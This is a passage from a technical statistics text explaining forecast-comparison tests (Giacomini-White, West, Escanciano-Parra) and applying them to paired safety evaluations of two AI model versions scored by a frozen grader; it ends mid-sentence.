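Economists who compared forecasting models in the 1990s mostly followed a theory that Kenneth West published in 1996. Their null hypothesis was that the two models would be equally accurate on average if their parameters took the values that the estimates approach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, replaced it with

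$$E[\Delta L_{t+1}(\hat\beta_t) \mid \mathcal F_t] = 0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Here $\Delta L_{t+1}$ is the loss differential in the next period, $\hat\beta_t$ is the set of parameter estimates behind the two forecasts, and $\mathcal F_t$ is everything the forecaster knows at time $t$. The hypothesis concerns the forecasts as the forecaster made them, including any errors in the estimates. It is also *conditional*, meaning that nothing the forecaster knows at time $t$ helps predict which forecast will do better in the next period.

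The first change means the test compares forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of data. Suppose one model is correct but has 50 coefficients, and its rival is slightly wrong but has only two. The large model forecasts better with unlimited data, but with ten years of data its coefficients may be so imprecise that the small model does better. An economist who has to publish a forecast next month cares about which model does better with the data available.

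The working paper *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) requires a finite estimation window. An economist with a window of 120 months estimates the parameters on months 1 to 120 and forecasts month 121, then estimates them again on months 2 to 121 and forecasts month 122, and so on. Each forecast rests on at most 120 observations, however many forecasts accumulate, so the estimates never converge to their limits. The finite window also lets the test compare nested models, because the estimate of a useless extra coefficient never shrinks to zero and the two models' forecasts stay different.

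### The test function and the statistic

No one can check every piece of information in $\mathcal F_t$, so Giacomini and White use a *test function* $h_t$, a short list of $q$ variables that the forecaster knows at time $t$ and suspects will predict the difference in accuracy. They suggest, for example, business-cycle indicators or the methods' recent relative performance. If the null hypothesis is true, none of these variables predicts the loss differential, so $E[h_t \Delta L_{t+1}] = 0$.

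For a safety evaluation, replace the period with a prompt and the loss differential with the paired difference $D_i$. The test function $h_i$ then holds features of prompt $i$, and the statistic is

$$T = P\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z, \qquad \bar Z = \frac1P\sum_i h_i D_i, \qquad \hat\Omega = \frac1P\sum_i D_i^2\, h_i h_i'.$$

The Wald statistic $T$ measures how far the $q$ averages in $\bar Z$ are from zero, in units of their standard errors and allowing for the correlations between them. If the null hypothesis is true and $P$ is large, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. The evaluator rejects the null at the 5% level when $T$ exceeds 3.84 with one feature, 5.99 with two or 26.3 with sixteen.

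The matrix $\hat\Omega$ measures variation around zero and not around the observed average, because the null hypothesis says that the average is zero. It also has no terms for correlation between neighbours. If nothing known today predicts tomorrow's loss differential, then today's loss differential doesn't either, so the two are uncorrelated. (For forecasts several periods ahead, Giacomini and White add covariance terms much like those in the Diebold-Mariano test.)

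The simplest Giacomini-White test sets $h_i = 1$ for every prompt. With yes-or-no grades, this is the same as McNemar's test, because $T$ reduces to $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, the square of McNemar's $z$. In the earlier worked case, $T$ is 5.8.

The evaluator has to know the features in $h_i$ before either version responds, so she can use harm category, language, prompt length or the presence of a jailbreak, but not features of the responses. Response features can produce false alarms even if A and B are the same model. Suppose both copies have a 5% chance of being flagged on every prompt, and the evaluator uses "the grader flagged A's response" as a feature. On prompts where A is flagged, A's grade is 1 and B's averages 0.05, so the average paired difference is −0.95. With enough prompts, she would be certain to conclude wrongly that B is safer.

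### Two harm categories with opposite gaps

A hypothetical test uses 2,000 independent prompts, half about drugs and half about hacking. B's flagged rate is 1 percentage point higher than A's on the drug prompts and 1 percentage point lower on the hacking prompts. The variance of the paired difference is 0.0225 in each category.

| Prompts | Number | Average difference | Standard error | $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
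| Drugs | 1,000 | +1.0 points | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Hacking | 1,000 | −1.0 points | 0.47 | −2.1 |
| All | 2,000 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |

The Diebold-Mariano statistic is exactly zero. For the conditional test, let $h_i$ be (1, 0) for a drug prompt and (0, 1) for a hacking prompt. Each category contains half of the prompts, so $\bar Z = (0.005, -0.005)$, and $\hat\Omega$ has 0.0225/2 = 0.01125 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

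$$T = 2000\left(\frac{0.005^2}{0.01125} + \frac{0.005^2}{0.01125}\right) \approx 8.9.$$

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is $e^{-T/2}$, or about 0.012. The evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the grade gap is zero in both categories, even though the average gap is zero.

When the features are category indicators, $T$ is the sum of the squared $z$ values, 4.4 for each category here. Separate tests would have given a p-value of 0.035 in each category, and neither would have been significant after a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which requires 0.025. The joint test rejects at the 5% level because it pools evidence from both categories. But it gives an improvement the same weight as a regression. A developer who sees only "$T$ = 8.9, $p$ = 0.012" can't tell whether B got worse somewhere, better somewhere, or both, so they also need the category averages.

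Giacomini and White also show how to get $T$ from any regression package. The evaluator regresses a column of ones on the columns of $h_i D_i$, without an intercept. $T$ equals the number of prompts times the uncentred $R^2$, which is the explained sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares around zero. In the example, $R^2$ is about 0.0044, and multiplying its unrounded value by 2,000 again gives 8.9.

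A second shortcut regresses $D_i$ on $h_i$ directly. It gives the same answer here only because the variance is the same in both categories. With yes-or-no grades, the average squared difference in a category is the share of prompts on which the two grades differ, and there is little reason for that share to be equal across categories. Suppose the grades differ on 10% of the 200 prompts in one category and on 1% of the 1,800 in another, and neither category has a real gap. The second shortcut would then reject about 31% of the time when it should reject 5%. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, saw a similar problem in simulated forecasts. When he used the previous loss differential as a feature and assumed a constant variance, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 5% when he used the right variance. The first regression is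 just as easy to run, so there is no good reason to use the second.

As in the Diebold-Mariano test, the evaluator must account for prompts that share a template, here by adding up $h_i D_i$ within each template before forming the products in $\hat\Omega$. If this multiplied every variance by 2.9, as in the earlier example with 100 templates, $T$ would fall from 8.9 to 3.1 and the p-value would rise to 0.22.

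### Which features to include

The test can only find patterns that involve the chosen features. An evaluator who used language alone would miss the opposite gaps on drugs and hacking if every language had the same mix of the two. Giacomini and White acknowledge that, for a given test function, the test may have no power against departures that matter.

Including every available feature can lower the test's power, because some features don't help predict the score gap. If the true gaps are +1 point in one category and −1 point in another, with 1,000 prompts in each, the test with two indicators rejects about 77% of the time. If 14 more categories of 1,000 prompts are added and none has a gap, the test with 16 indicators rejects about 39% of the time, even though it uses eight times as many prompts.

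Small categories cause a further problem. The chi-squared approximation needs a reasonable number of discordant pairs in each category, and if a category has none, $\hat\Omega$ has a zero on its diagonal and the formula cannot be evaluated. It is sensible to merge small categories before looking at the grades, because trying several groupings and reporting the one with the smallest p-value is data mining.

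### Choosing a version with the result

Giacomini and White proposed a rule for choosing between the methods after the test rejects. If the features $h_t$ predicted the loss differential in the past, their current values may predict which method will do better next. The economist regresses the past loss differentials on $h_t$ to get coefficients $\hat\alpha$, computes the predicted difference $h_T'\hat\alpha$ from the current values, and picks the method with the lower predicted loss. The rule can include a threshold so that a tiny predicted difference does not trigger a switch.

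For category indicators, the coefficients are the average differences in each category, here +1 and −1 point. A developer that can classify a request before answering it could keep A for drug questions and use B for hacking questions. More realistically, a company that builds on the model can weight the averages by its own traffic. If 80% of its sensitive requests concern drugs and 20% concern hacking, the predicted difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 points, in favour of staying with A. The standard error of that prediction is about 0.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, and the company's choice is unclear even though the joint test was significant.

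### Why the training of a frozen grader does not matter to the test

Giacomini and White state their hypothesis in terms of the estimates actually used to make the forecasts. The same approach works for graders, and the mathematics is much simpler than theirs when the prompts are independent.

Write $\hat\theta$ for the frozen grader's parameters, prompt and threshold. The grade gap under this particular grader is

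$$\Delta(\hat\theta) = E[D_i \mid \hat\theta].$$

Suppose the evaluator fixes the grader first and then draws $P$ prompts independently from some pool, runs both versions on each prompt and grades the responses. Once $\hat\theta$ is fixed, the grader is simply a function that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Each $D_i$ is the same function applied to a fresh, independent draw, so the $D_i$ are themselves independent and have the same distribution. They lie between −1 and 1, so their variance is finite. If it is also above zero, the ordinary central limit theorem gives

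$$\frac{\bar D - \Delta(\hat\theta)}{\widehat{SE}(\bar D)} \;\to\; N(0,1) \qquad \text{as } P \to \infty.$$

The argument holds for any value of $\hat\theta$, so it doesn't matter how the developers arrived at it. They could have trained the grader on 100,000 labels or on 50, stopped the training too early, or overfitted it badly. The argument doesn't involve $R$, the number of labelled examples, so $R$ need not be large or grow with $P$. The grader can also be random, such as a prompted language model with a temperature above zero, as long as each call is independent of the others, because its randomness is then part of the draw. The same reasoning applies to $h_i D_i$ and therefore to the Giacomini-White statistic.

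The argument requires the grader to be independent of the evaluation prompts and responses. If the evaluator tries five graders on the evaluation data and keeps the one with the most striking result, $\hat\theta$ depends on the same data used to compute the $D_i$, so conditioning on $\hat\theta$ changes the distribution of the $D_i$.

The result is weaker than it may look. A "grader" that flagged every response longer than 200 words would satisfy every condition. The test would then be a perfectly valid test of whether B gives long responses more often than A. In general,

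$$\Delta(\hat\theta) = E[H_i^B - H_i^A] + \Big(E[G_i^B - H_i^B \mid \hat\theta] - E[G_i^A - H_i^A \mid \hat\theta]\Big).$$

The first term is the harm gap, and the second is the difference between the grader's average errors on the two versions. The central limit theorem applies to their sum and does not show how much of it comes from each term.

The result also doesn't extend to a retrained grader. If the developers collect new labels and train again, they get a new $\hat\theta$ with its own grade gap. The estimated gap might be +0.8 points under the first grader and −0.3 under the second, with narrow intervals around both. Both calculations would be correct, because the intervals are for different quantities.

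### When the null hypothesis averages over graders

An evaluator might want to make the broader claim that graders trained this way give both versions the same grade on average. That null hypothesis is $E[\Delta(\hat\theta)] = 0$, where the expectation runs over all the training samples that the developers might have collected. The test is invalid for this null hypothesis. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, a short note by McCracken (2020), shows why with a counterexample. The algebra is in an earlier working paper, McCracken (2019), *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, which has the same title as Giacomini and White's paper.

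Suppose an outcome equals a constant $a$ plus independent noise, $y_t = a + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. One forecaster always predicts zero. The other averages the first $R$ observations once and predicts that average, $\bar y_R$, from then on. Ignoring $a$ adds $a^2$ to the first forecaster's expected squared error. The second forecaster's estimation error, $\bar\varepsilon_R$, is the average noise in those $R$ observations, and it adds $\sigma^2/R$ on average. McCracken sets $a = \sigma/\sqrt R$ so that these two amounts are equal. Averaged over all the samples the second forecaster might have drawn, the forecasts are equally accurate, so the null hypothesis of equal unconditional accuracy is true.

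The loss differential, the first forecaster's squared error minus the second's, works out as

$$\Delta L_{t+1} = 2\,\bar y_R\,\varepsilon_{t+1} + \left(a^2 - \bar\varepsilon_R^2\right).$$

The first term is fresh noise each period and averages out. The second depends only on the original $R$ observations and is the same in every period. With $R = 25$ and $\sigma = 1$, $a$ is 0.2. If the estimate is off by 0.3, the second term is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, so the forecast of zero is better by 0.05 in the long run. The test statistic grows with $\sqrt P$ and eventually passes any critical value. This rejection is correct if the question is about this one estimate, but it is a false alarm if the question is about all the estimates the forecaster might have had.

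The counterexample depends on two things together: the *fixed scheme*, in which the forecaster estimates the parameters once, and the unconditional null hypothesis. McCracken simulated 5,000 samples for each of several designs, with forecasts one period ahead. For $R = 25$, the tests rejected a true null hypothesis at the nominal 5% level this often:

| Null hypothesis and scheme | $P=25$ | $P=75$ | $P=175$ | $P=1{,}000$ |
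| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional, estimated once | 15% | 24% | 39% | 70% |
| Unconditional, rolling window | 7% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Conditional, estimated once | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The estimation error in a rolling window changes as old observations drop out, so it averages out over a long evaluation. The conditional null hypothesis must hold for the particular estimate the forecaster drew, so there is no leftover constant.

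McCracken's result corrects both earlier papers. Giacomini and White had written that the fixed scheme met their conditions. Diebold had claimed that Assumption DM is enough to make the test statistic asymptotically normal. The differentials in the counterexample satisfy Assumption DM, but those a thousand periods apart are as strongly correlated as adjacent ones. The assumption therefore needs an extra condition, that the dependence fades as the time between differentials grows.

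A frozen grader is an instance of the fixed scheme, since the developers train it once and the evaluator uses it on every prompt. The statistic splits in the same way:

$$\frac{\bar D}{\widehat{SE}(\bar D)} \approx N(0,1) + \frac{\sqrt P\,\Delta(\hat\theta)}{\sigma_D},$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired difference. If the null hypothesis is $\Delta(\hat\theta) = 0$, the second term vanishes and the test is valid. If it is only that $\Delta(\hat\theta)$ averages zero over training samples, the second term is a random number that grows with the evaluation. For illustration, suppose that retraining shifts the grade gap by about half a point (a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 points), and take the variance of 0.022 from the earlier worked case. The test would falsely reject 12% of the time with 500 prompts, 28% with 2,000 and 69% with 20,000.

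To test the broader claim, the evaluator needs several graders. She could train five on separate sets of labels, give each its own evaluation prompts, and run a t-test on the five average differences, with four degrees of freedom. This is expensive, and most evaluators have no reason to do it, because the average grade gap over hypothetical graders can be as far from the harm gap as a single grader's grade gap. It is simpler to report only that B scores worse than A under this grader.

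### Whether the conditional null hypothesis can be true

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, raised a more basic objection to Giacomini and White's test. They argued that its null hypothesis is never true when economists estimate the parameters over a rolling window. For two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ under squared error,

$$\Delta L_{t+1} = (y_{t+1}-f_1)^2 - (y_{t+1}-f_2)^2 = (f_1 + f_2 - 2y_{t+1})(f_1 - f_2).$$

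The forecaster knows $f_1$ and $f_2$ at time $t$. If they differ, the expected loss differential is zero only if

$$E[y_{t+1} \mid \mathcal F_t] = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{2}.$$

The outcome's expected value must lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts in every period. If the forecasts for inflation are 2% and 3%, expected inflation must be 2.5%. If the economists re-estimate their models next month and forecast 2.2% and 3.4%, expected inflation must move to 2.8%. Expected inflation would have to change with the economists' estimation errors, which is an absurd account of how prices behave.

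Giacomini and White's working paper includes the condition, and they used it to create artificial data for their simulations. Zhu and Timmermann objected that real data would not satisfy it. They added a second argument that does not depend on estimation. If the outcome's expected value depends on the distant past, as it does in many standard time-series models, then the midpoint of two forecasts that use only the last $m$ observations cannot equal that value.

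"Never" was too strong, because McCracken constructed examples, under both the fixed scheme and a rolling window, in which the forecaster estimates a parameter and the null hypothesis holds. In the fixed case, one forecast is zero, the other is the average of the first $R$ observations, and each later outcome is half of that average plus noise. He still calls the hypothesis "extremely narrow" and notes that it can't hold for three banks at once. If expected inflation is midway between Morgan Stanley's forecast and J.P. Morgan's, it can't also be midway between Morgan Stanley's and Goldman Sachs's unless J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always agree. In a revised version of their paper, Zhu and Timmermann say that the condition "fails in many situations" and give their own examples in which it holds, including one where two forecasters misjudge the persistence of a series by the same amount in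 opposite directions.

None of this rules out the conditional null hypothesis for a frozen grader. The midpoint result comes from squared error around an outcome, and a paired difference of grades involves no squared error and no outcome. The argument about the distant past doesn't apply to independently drawn prompts, which have no past. With category indicators, the hypothesis is that the grader flags A and B equally often in each category. This can be true, since it holds for any features and any grader if A and B are the same model under two names. Zhu and Timmermann also state that their objection does not apply to the unconditional null hypothesis, so it does not affect the Diebold-Mariano test of the average grade gap.

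A version of the objection applies if a developer keeps retraining the grader. Suppose the developer compares A and B on live traffic every week, each time with a grader retrained on the latest human labels. Each week's grader has its own grade gap, and the conditional null hypothesis requires all of those gaps to be zero, which is implausible. The developer can still test whether the average gap over many weeks is zero, but graders from neighbouring weeks are trained on mostly the same labels, so the weekly differences are correlated and the simple variance in $\hat\Omega$ is wrong.

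For forecasts like these, Zhu and Timmermann recommend splitting the series into a few long blocks and running a t-test on the block averages. They simulated 1,000 forecasts with a window of ten observations and strongly skewed noise, then tested the hypothesis of equal average accuracy, which was true, at the 5% level. The test using Giacomini and White's simple formula rejected the hypothesis 51% of the time, compared with 34% for a Diebold-Mariano test with a standard correction for correlation and 8% for the block test.

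Even with a frozen grader, two versions that really differ are unlikely to have exactly equal flagged rates in every category, so in practice the test needs to detect differences that matter. It has done this poorly in forecasting. In McCracken's simulations with a rolling window of the wrong length, the test usually detected the departure from the null less than 25% of the time unless it had 1,000 forecasts. When Zhu and Timmermann compared two simple forecasts of US inflation on data from 1947 to 2022, the Giacomini-White statistic was not significant at 1.45, but a direct test of the midpoint condition gave 4.56. A safety evaluator has no outcome and so no midpoint to test, but can report the gap in each category with its interval and compare it with a margin chosen in advance.

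## Zero-mean score and fast rates, the conditions for ignoring estimation error

Some questions, as in Kenneth West's theory, are about the values that estimates would approach with unlimited data, rather than the estimates themselves. For example, an economist who asks whether unemployment helps to predict inflation at all wants an answer that doesn't depend on which twenty years of data she has. But she can only evaluate forecasts made with her estimates, so she needs to know when she can ignore the estimation error. For a learned grader, the limit is similarly the grader that its developers would get with unlimited labels.

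*Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability* (West, 1996) developed the theory for regression models, and it works when they have few parameters. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (Escanciano and Parra, 2024) extended it to methods that may have more parameters than observations. This extension relies on two conditions, a zero-mean score and a fast rate of convergence.

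### Sampling error and estimation risk

The economist estimates the parameters on $R$ observations and evaluates the forecasts on $P$ later ones. Let $\hat\theta_R$ be the estimate and $\theta_0$ its limit. She gets the estimate by minimising the training loss $h_t(\theta)$, so $\theta_0$ minimises $E[h_t(\theta)]$. The evaluated quantity $f_t(\theta)$ may differ from the training loss. It could be the squared error of one forecast or the loss differential between two, in which case $\theta$ contains the parameters of both models.

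Her target is $E[f_t(\theta_0)]$, and she estimates it with the average of $f_t(\hat\theta_R)$ over the evaluation period. Scaled by $\sqrt P$, her error has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sqrt P\Big(\frac1P\sum_t f_t(\theta_0) - E[f_t(\theta_0)]\Big)}_{\text{sampling error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt P\,\frac1P\sum_t \big(f_t(\hat\theta_R) - f_t(\theta_0)\big)}_{\text{estimation risk}}.$$

If she knew $\theta_0$, the only error would be sampling error, and the ordinary standard error would be correct. *Estimation risk* is the extra error from using $\hat\theta_R$ instead. If it shrinks to zero, the usual interval of the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is valid for her target.

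For small errors in the parameters, a first-order expansion gives

$$f_t(\hat\theta_R) - f_t(\theta_0) \approx \dot f_t(\theta_0)'(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0).$$

The derivative $\dot f_t$ is the *score of the loss*. This is a technical term and has nothing to do with a score on a test. Averaging over the evaluation period gives

$$\text{estimation risk} \approx \sqrt{\frac PR}\; E[\dot f_t(\theta_0)]'\,\sqrt R(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0).$$

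In a model with few parameters, $\sqrt R(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0)$ converges to a normal distribution as $R$ grows. Estimation risk therefore vanishes when either $P/R$ goes to zero, meaning the economist has far more data for training than for evaluation, or the score has mean zero, meaning the changes in loss from a small parameter error average to zero across periods.

If neither is true, the variance of the total error is

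$$V_f + \frac PR\, F'\Sigma F, \qquad F = E[\dot f_t(\theta_0)],$$

where $V_f$ is the long-run variance of $f_t(\theta_0)$ and $\Sigma$ is the variance of $\sqrt R(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0)$. This version of the formula applies when the economist estimates the parameters once. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, also give the versions for economists who keep re-estimating. With $P = R$, the second term then counts for two thirds as much with a rolling window and 61% as much with a window that grows, but a covariance between the two kinds of error comes in as well. With a growing window, the extra terms sometimes cancel.

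A simple example shows the difference the score makes. Suppose inflation is a constant plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the economist forecasts it with the average of the first $R$ observations. She wants to test whether her forecasts are biased, so $f_t$ is the forecast error itself. Its derivative with respect to the forecast is −1 in every period, which does not average to zero. Her average forecast error is the average noise in the evaluation period minus the average noise in the training period, so its variance is

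$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R} = \frac{\sigma^2}{P}\Big(1 + \frac PR\Big).$$

A nominal 5% test that uses only $\sigma^2/P$ as the variance rejects 17% of the time when $P = R$ and 6% of the time when $R$ is ten times $P$.

Now suppose she wants the mean squared error of the same forecasts, with $P = R = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$. Write $\bar\varepsilon_P$ and $\bar\varepsilon_R$ for the average noise in the two periods. The average squared error is

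$$\frac1P\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2 \;-\; 2\,\bar\varepsilon_P\,\bar\varepsilon_R \;+\; \bar\varepsilon_R^2.$$

The average of $\varepsilon_t^2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The product has a standard deviation of only 0.02, and $\bar\varepsilon_R^2$ averages only 0.01, so the estimation error hardly matters here, even though it is the same as before.

West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, developed tests for bias and for correlation between forecast errors and predictors. Correcting for estimation error can change a test's conclusion. Anatolyev (2007), in *Inference About Predictive Ability When There Are Many Predictors*, tested a model of US housing starts for bias, using 210 months to estimate it and 210 to evaluate it. The test statistic was −2.36 without the correction, which is significant at the 5% level, and −1.67 with it, which is not.

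West's theory also requires a variance above zero, which rules out nested models that forecast equally well at $\theta_0$. For those, Clark and McCracken describe other statistics, such as the sum of the loss differentials divided by the larger model's mean squared error. Their limiting distributions are not normal, so the critical values must come from special tables or a bootstrap.

### Training and evaluating with the same loss

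A score usually has mean zero because the economist trains and evaluates with the same loss. By definition $\theta_0$ minimises $E[h_t(\theta)]$, so the derivative of that expectation is zero at $\theta_0$. If $f_t = h_t$, the derivative of $E[f_t(\theta)]$ is zero there too. In a least-squares regression of $Y_t$ on predictors $X_t$, for instance,

$$E[\dot f_t(\theta_0)] = -2E[X_t(Y_t - \theta_0'X_t)] = 0,$$

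because least squares chooses the coefficients that leave the errors uncorrelated with the predictors. The argument carries over to a loss differential if both models meet the condition. It also assumes that the training and evaluation data have the same distribution, since a minimum for one population need not be a minimum for another.

This covers much of forecasting practice. Escanciano and Parra cite Tilmann Gneiting's finding that 83% of the papers evaluating forecasts in two econometrics journals in 2008 used squared error. The condition also holds for yes-or-no outcomes if the economist fits the model by maximum likelihood and evaluates it with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

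It can fail when she fits a model by least squares and evaluates it with absolute error. Take a forecast that is a single number $c$. The slope of the expected absolute error is

$$\frac{d}{dc}E|Y - c| = \Pr(Y < c) - \Pr(Y > c),$$

which is zero at the median. Least squares estimates the mean. If the outcome has an exponential distribution with mean 1, about 63% of outcomes fall below the mean and 37% above it, so the slope at the mean is 0.26. Estimating the mean 0.1 too high raises the expected absolute error by about 0.03, and estimating it slightly too low reduces the error. With $P = R$, this adds about 15% to the variance, and that is with only one estimated parameter.

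If the distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide and the slope is zero. Escanciano and Parra therefore list absolute error among the losses with a zero-mean score, assuming that forecast errors are symmetric. They list squared error with different weights for over- and under-prediction as a "maybe". An economist who evaluates forecasts by absolute error could avoid the problem by fitting the model with absolute error too. She could also adjust the evaluated quantity until its score averages zero, an idea behind some of the corrections that use human labels.

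### When a zero-mean score is not enough

A zero-mean score removes only the first-order effect of estimation error. The next term in the expansion is

$$\frac{\sqrt P}{2}\,(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0)'\,E[\ddot f_t(\theta_0)]\,(\hat\theta_R - \theta_0),$$

where $\ddot f_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a loss with a minimum at $\theta_0$, this term is positive whichever way the estimates err, so the errors in different parameters add up. Each of $k$ parameters contributes an amount proportional to $1/R$, and the total is proportional to $\sqrt P\,k/R$.

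Anatolyev studied this case by letting the number of predictors $k$ grow with the data. If $Pk^2/R^2$ goes to zero, the extra term from estimation error has no effect. If it approaches a positive constant, the test statistic is still approximately normal but centred at the wrong value. If it grows without limit, estimation error dominates the other terms.

In his main example, the predictors are independent standard normal variables and the evaluated quantity is squared error. The estimated model's expected loss exceeds the target by about $k\sigma^2/R$, while the sampling error has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/P}$. With 16 predictors and $P = R = 200$, these come to 0.08 and 0.10 when $\sigma = 1$. Subtracting the expected excess from the average loss removes most of the problem. He ran 100,000 simulations to see how often a nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis:

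| Training data $R$ | Evaluation data $P$ | Predictors $k$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 200 | 4 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 200 | 16 | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 200 | 32 | 46.8% | 13.8% |
| 300 | 100 | 16 | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 300 | 16 | 57.8% | 19.2% |

Without a zero-mean score, $Pk/R$ has to go to zero. This is a much stricter requirement, because $Pk/R$ is $R/k$ times as large as $Pk^2/R^2$. Anatolyev showed this by making the predictors correlated with the errors. With 2,000 training observations, 100 evaluation observations and 32 predictors, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 15% of the time, compared with 6% after he corrected the variance. This happened even though $P/R$ was only 0.05, which might seem small enough for West's first case to apply.

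For two models fitted by least squares, the expected excess is $(k_2\sigma_2^2 - k_1\sigma_1^2)/R$, which largely cancels if the models are about equally complex, but not if a large model is compared with a simple benchmark. Anatolyev compared a housing model with 12 predictors to a three-parameter autoregression, which predicts housing starts from their own past. He estimated both on 313 months and evaluated them on 105. The larger model forecast worse, with a statistic of 2.04, or 1.54 after the correction. The uncorrected statistic applies to Giacomini and White's question and the corrected one to West's, where the evidence against the larger model is weak.

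### A Gaussian example

Escanciano and Parra use a deliberately favourable case to show how the problem grows in large models. The outcome is $Y_t = \theta_0'X_t + \varepsilon_t$ with independent normal noise, the model is correct, and the economist both trains and evaluates with squared error. Write $\delta = \hat\theta_R - \theta_0$ for the error in the coefficients. Then

$$f_t(\hat\theta_R) - f_t(\theta_0) = (\varepsilon_t - \delta'X_t)^2 - \varepsilon_t^2 = -2\varepsilon_t\,\delta'X_t + (\delta'X_t)^2.$$

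Let $\hat r_R^2$ be the average of $(\delta'X_t)^2$ over the evaluation period. This is the squared distance between the predictions from the estimated and the true coefficients. Given the predictors and the estimates, the only randomness left is in the noise, so

$$\text{estimation risk} \sim N\big(\sqrt P\,\hat r_R^2,\; 4\sigma^2\hat r_R^2\big).$$

As the predictions converge, $\hat r_R^2$ goes to zero, and so does the variance. The mean has an extra factor of $\sqrt P$, so it can grow even as the predictions improve.

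The effect can be large for a model that predicts well. With 10,000 evaluation observations, noise with variance 1 and $\hat r_R^2$ of 0.01, estimation risk moves the centre of the usual 95% interval by 0.7 standard errors, and the interval covers the target about 89% of the time. If $\hat r_R^2$ is 0.05, coverage falls to about 8%. With 100 evaluation observations, coverage would be near 94% even if $\hat r_R^2$ were 0.05.

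How quickly $\hat r_R^2$ shrinks depends on the problem. With $p$ predictors and only weak assumptions about them, the guarantee is what statisticians call a *slow rate*:

$$\hat r_R^2 \approx \lVert\theta_0\rVert_1\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{R}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt P\,\hat r_R^2 \approx \lVert\theta_0\rVert_1\sqrt{\frac{P\log p}{R}},$$

where $\lVert\theta_0\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If $P$ and $R$ grow together, their ratio stays fixed while $\log p$ increases, and the mean of the estimation risk goes to infinity. A cleverer algorithm would not solve this. Escanciano and Parra use a known lower bound to show that for every possible estimator there are coefficients that make $\sqrt P\,\hat r_R^2$ at least this large, up to a constant. To do better, the economist has to assume something more about the data.

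### The general theorem

Escanciano and Parra's general result has four assumptions. In the notation used here, $m(\theta, X_t)$ is the model's prediction and $E_Z$ is an expectation over a new observation with the estimate held fixed.

**A1.** Both $P$ and $R$ go to infinity, and $P/R$ approaches a finite limit, which may be above zero.

**A2.** The average change in loss on the evaluation data is close to its expected value:

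$$\sqrt P\left(\frac1P\sum_t\big[f_t(\hat\theta_R) - f_t(\theta_0)\big] - E_Z\big[f_t(\hat\theta_R) - f_t(\theta_0)\big]\right) \to 0.$$

**A3.** The score has mean zero, and the expected increase in loss is proportional, within constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, to the squared change in the predictions:

$$C_1E\big[(m(\theta,X_t) - m(\theta_0,X_t))^2\big] \le E[f_t(\theta) - f_t(\theta_0)] \le C_2E\big[(m(\theta,X_t) - m(\theta_0,X_t))^2\big].$$

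**A4.** The estimator has a *fast rate*:

$$\sqrt P\,E_Z\big[(m(\hat\theta_R,X_t) - m(\theta_0,X_t))^2\big] \to 0.$$

Under these assumptions, estimation risk goes to zero. By A2, we can replace the estimation risk with $\sqrt P\,E_Z[f_t(\hat\theta_R) - f_t(\theta_0)]$. By A3, this is at most $C_2$ times the quantity in A4, which goes to zero.

A2 is the easiest of these conditions to satisfy when the observations are independent and the estimate comes from separate data. The variance of the scaled average then equals the variance of a single change in loss, which goes to zero as the two sets of predictions converge. A3 rules out evaluation losses whose minimum is not at $\theta_0$. For squared error and a linear model, both constants are 1.

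A4 is the hard condition to meet. If $P$ is proportional to $R$, the squared prediction error has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt R$, so the slow rate of $1/\sqrt R$ is not quite enough. An ordinary regression with a fixed number of coefficients easily meets A4, because its squared prediction error shrinks like $1/R$. With $k$ coefficients the squared error shrinks like $k/R$, which gives Anatolyev's condition that $Pk^2/R^2$ go to zero. A4 concerns only the predictions, so individual parameters don't have to converge quickly if the predictions do.

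### The Lasso

The *Lasso* is a regression for problems with many predictors. It minimises

$$\frac1R\sum_{t=1}^R(Y_t - \theta'X_t)^2 + \lambda_R\sum_{j=1}^p|\theta_j|,$$

and the penalty sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero. Escanciano and Parra show that it has a fast rate if the true model is *sparse*, with at most $s$ coefficients different from zero, and

$$\frac{s}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_X)}\,\frac{\log p}{\sqrt R} \to 0.$$

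Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_X)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $E[X_tX_t']$. It is close to zero when some predictors nearly duplicate others, which makes their coefficients hard to tell apart. The condition follows from the usual fast rate for the Lasso, which gives a squared prediction error of about $s\log p/R$ when the predictors are well behaved. Multiplying this by $\sqrt P$ gives $\sqrt{P/R}$ times $s\log p/\sqrt R$.

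The theorem also requires a stationary series whose dependence fades exponentially, variables without very heavy tails, and a penalty $\lambda_R$ of about $\sqrt{\log p/R}$. Then

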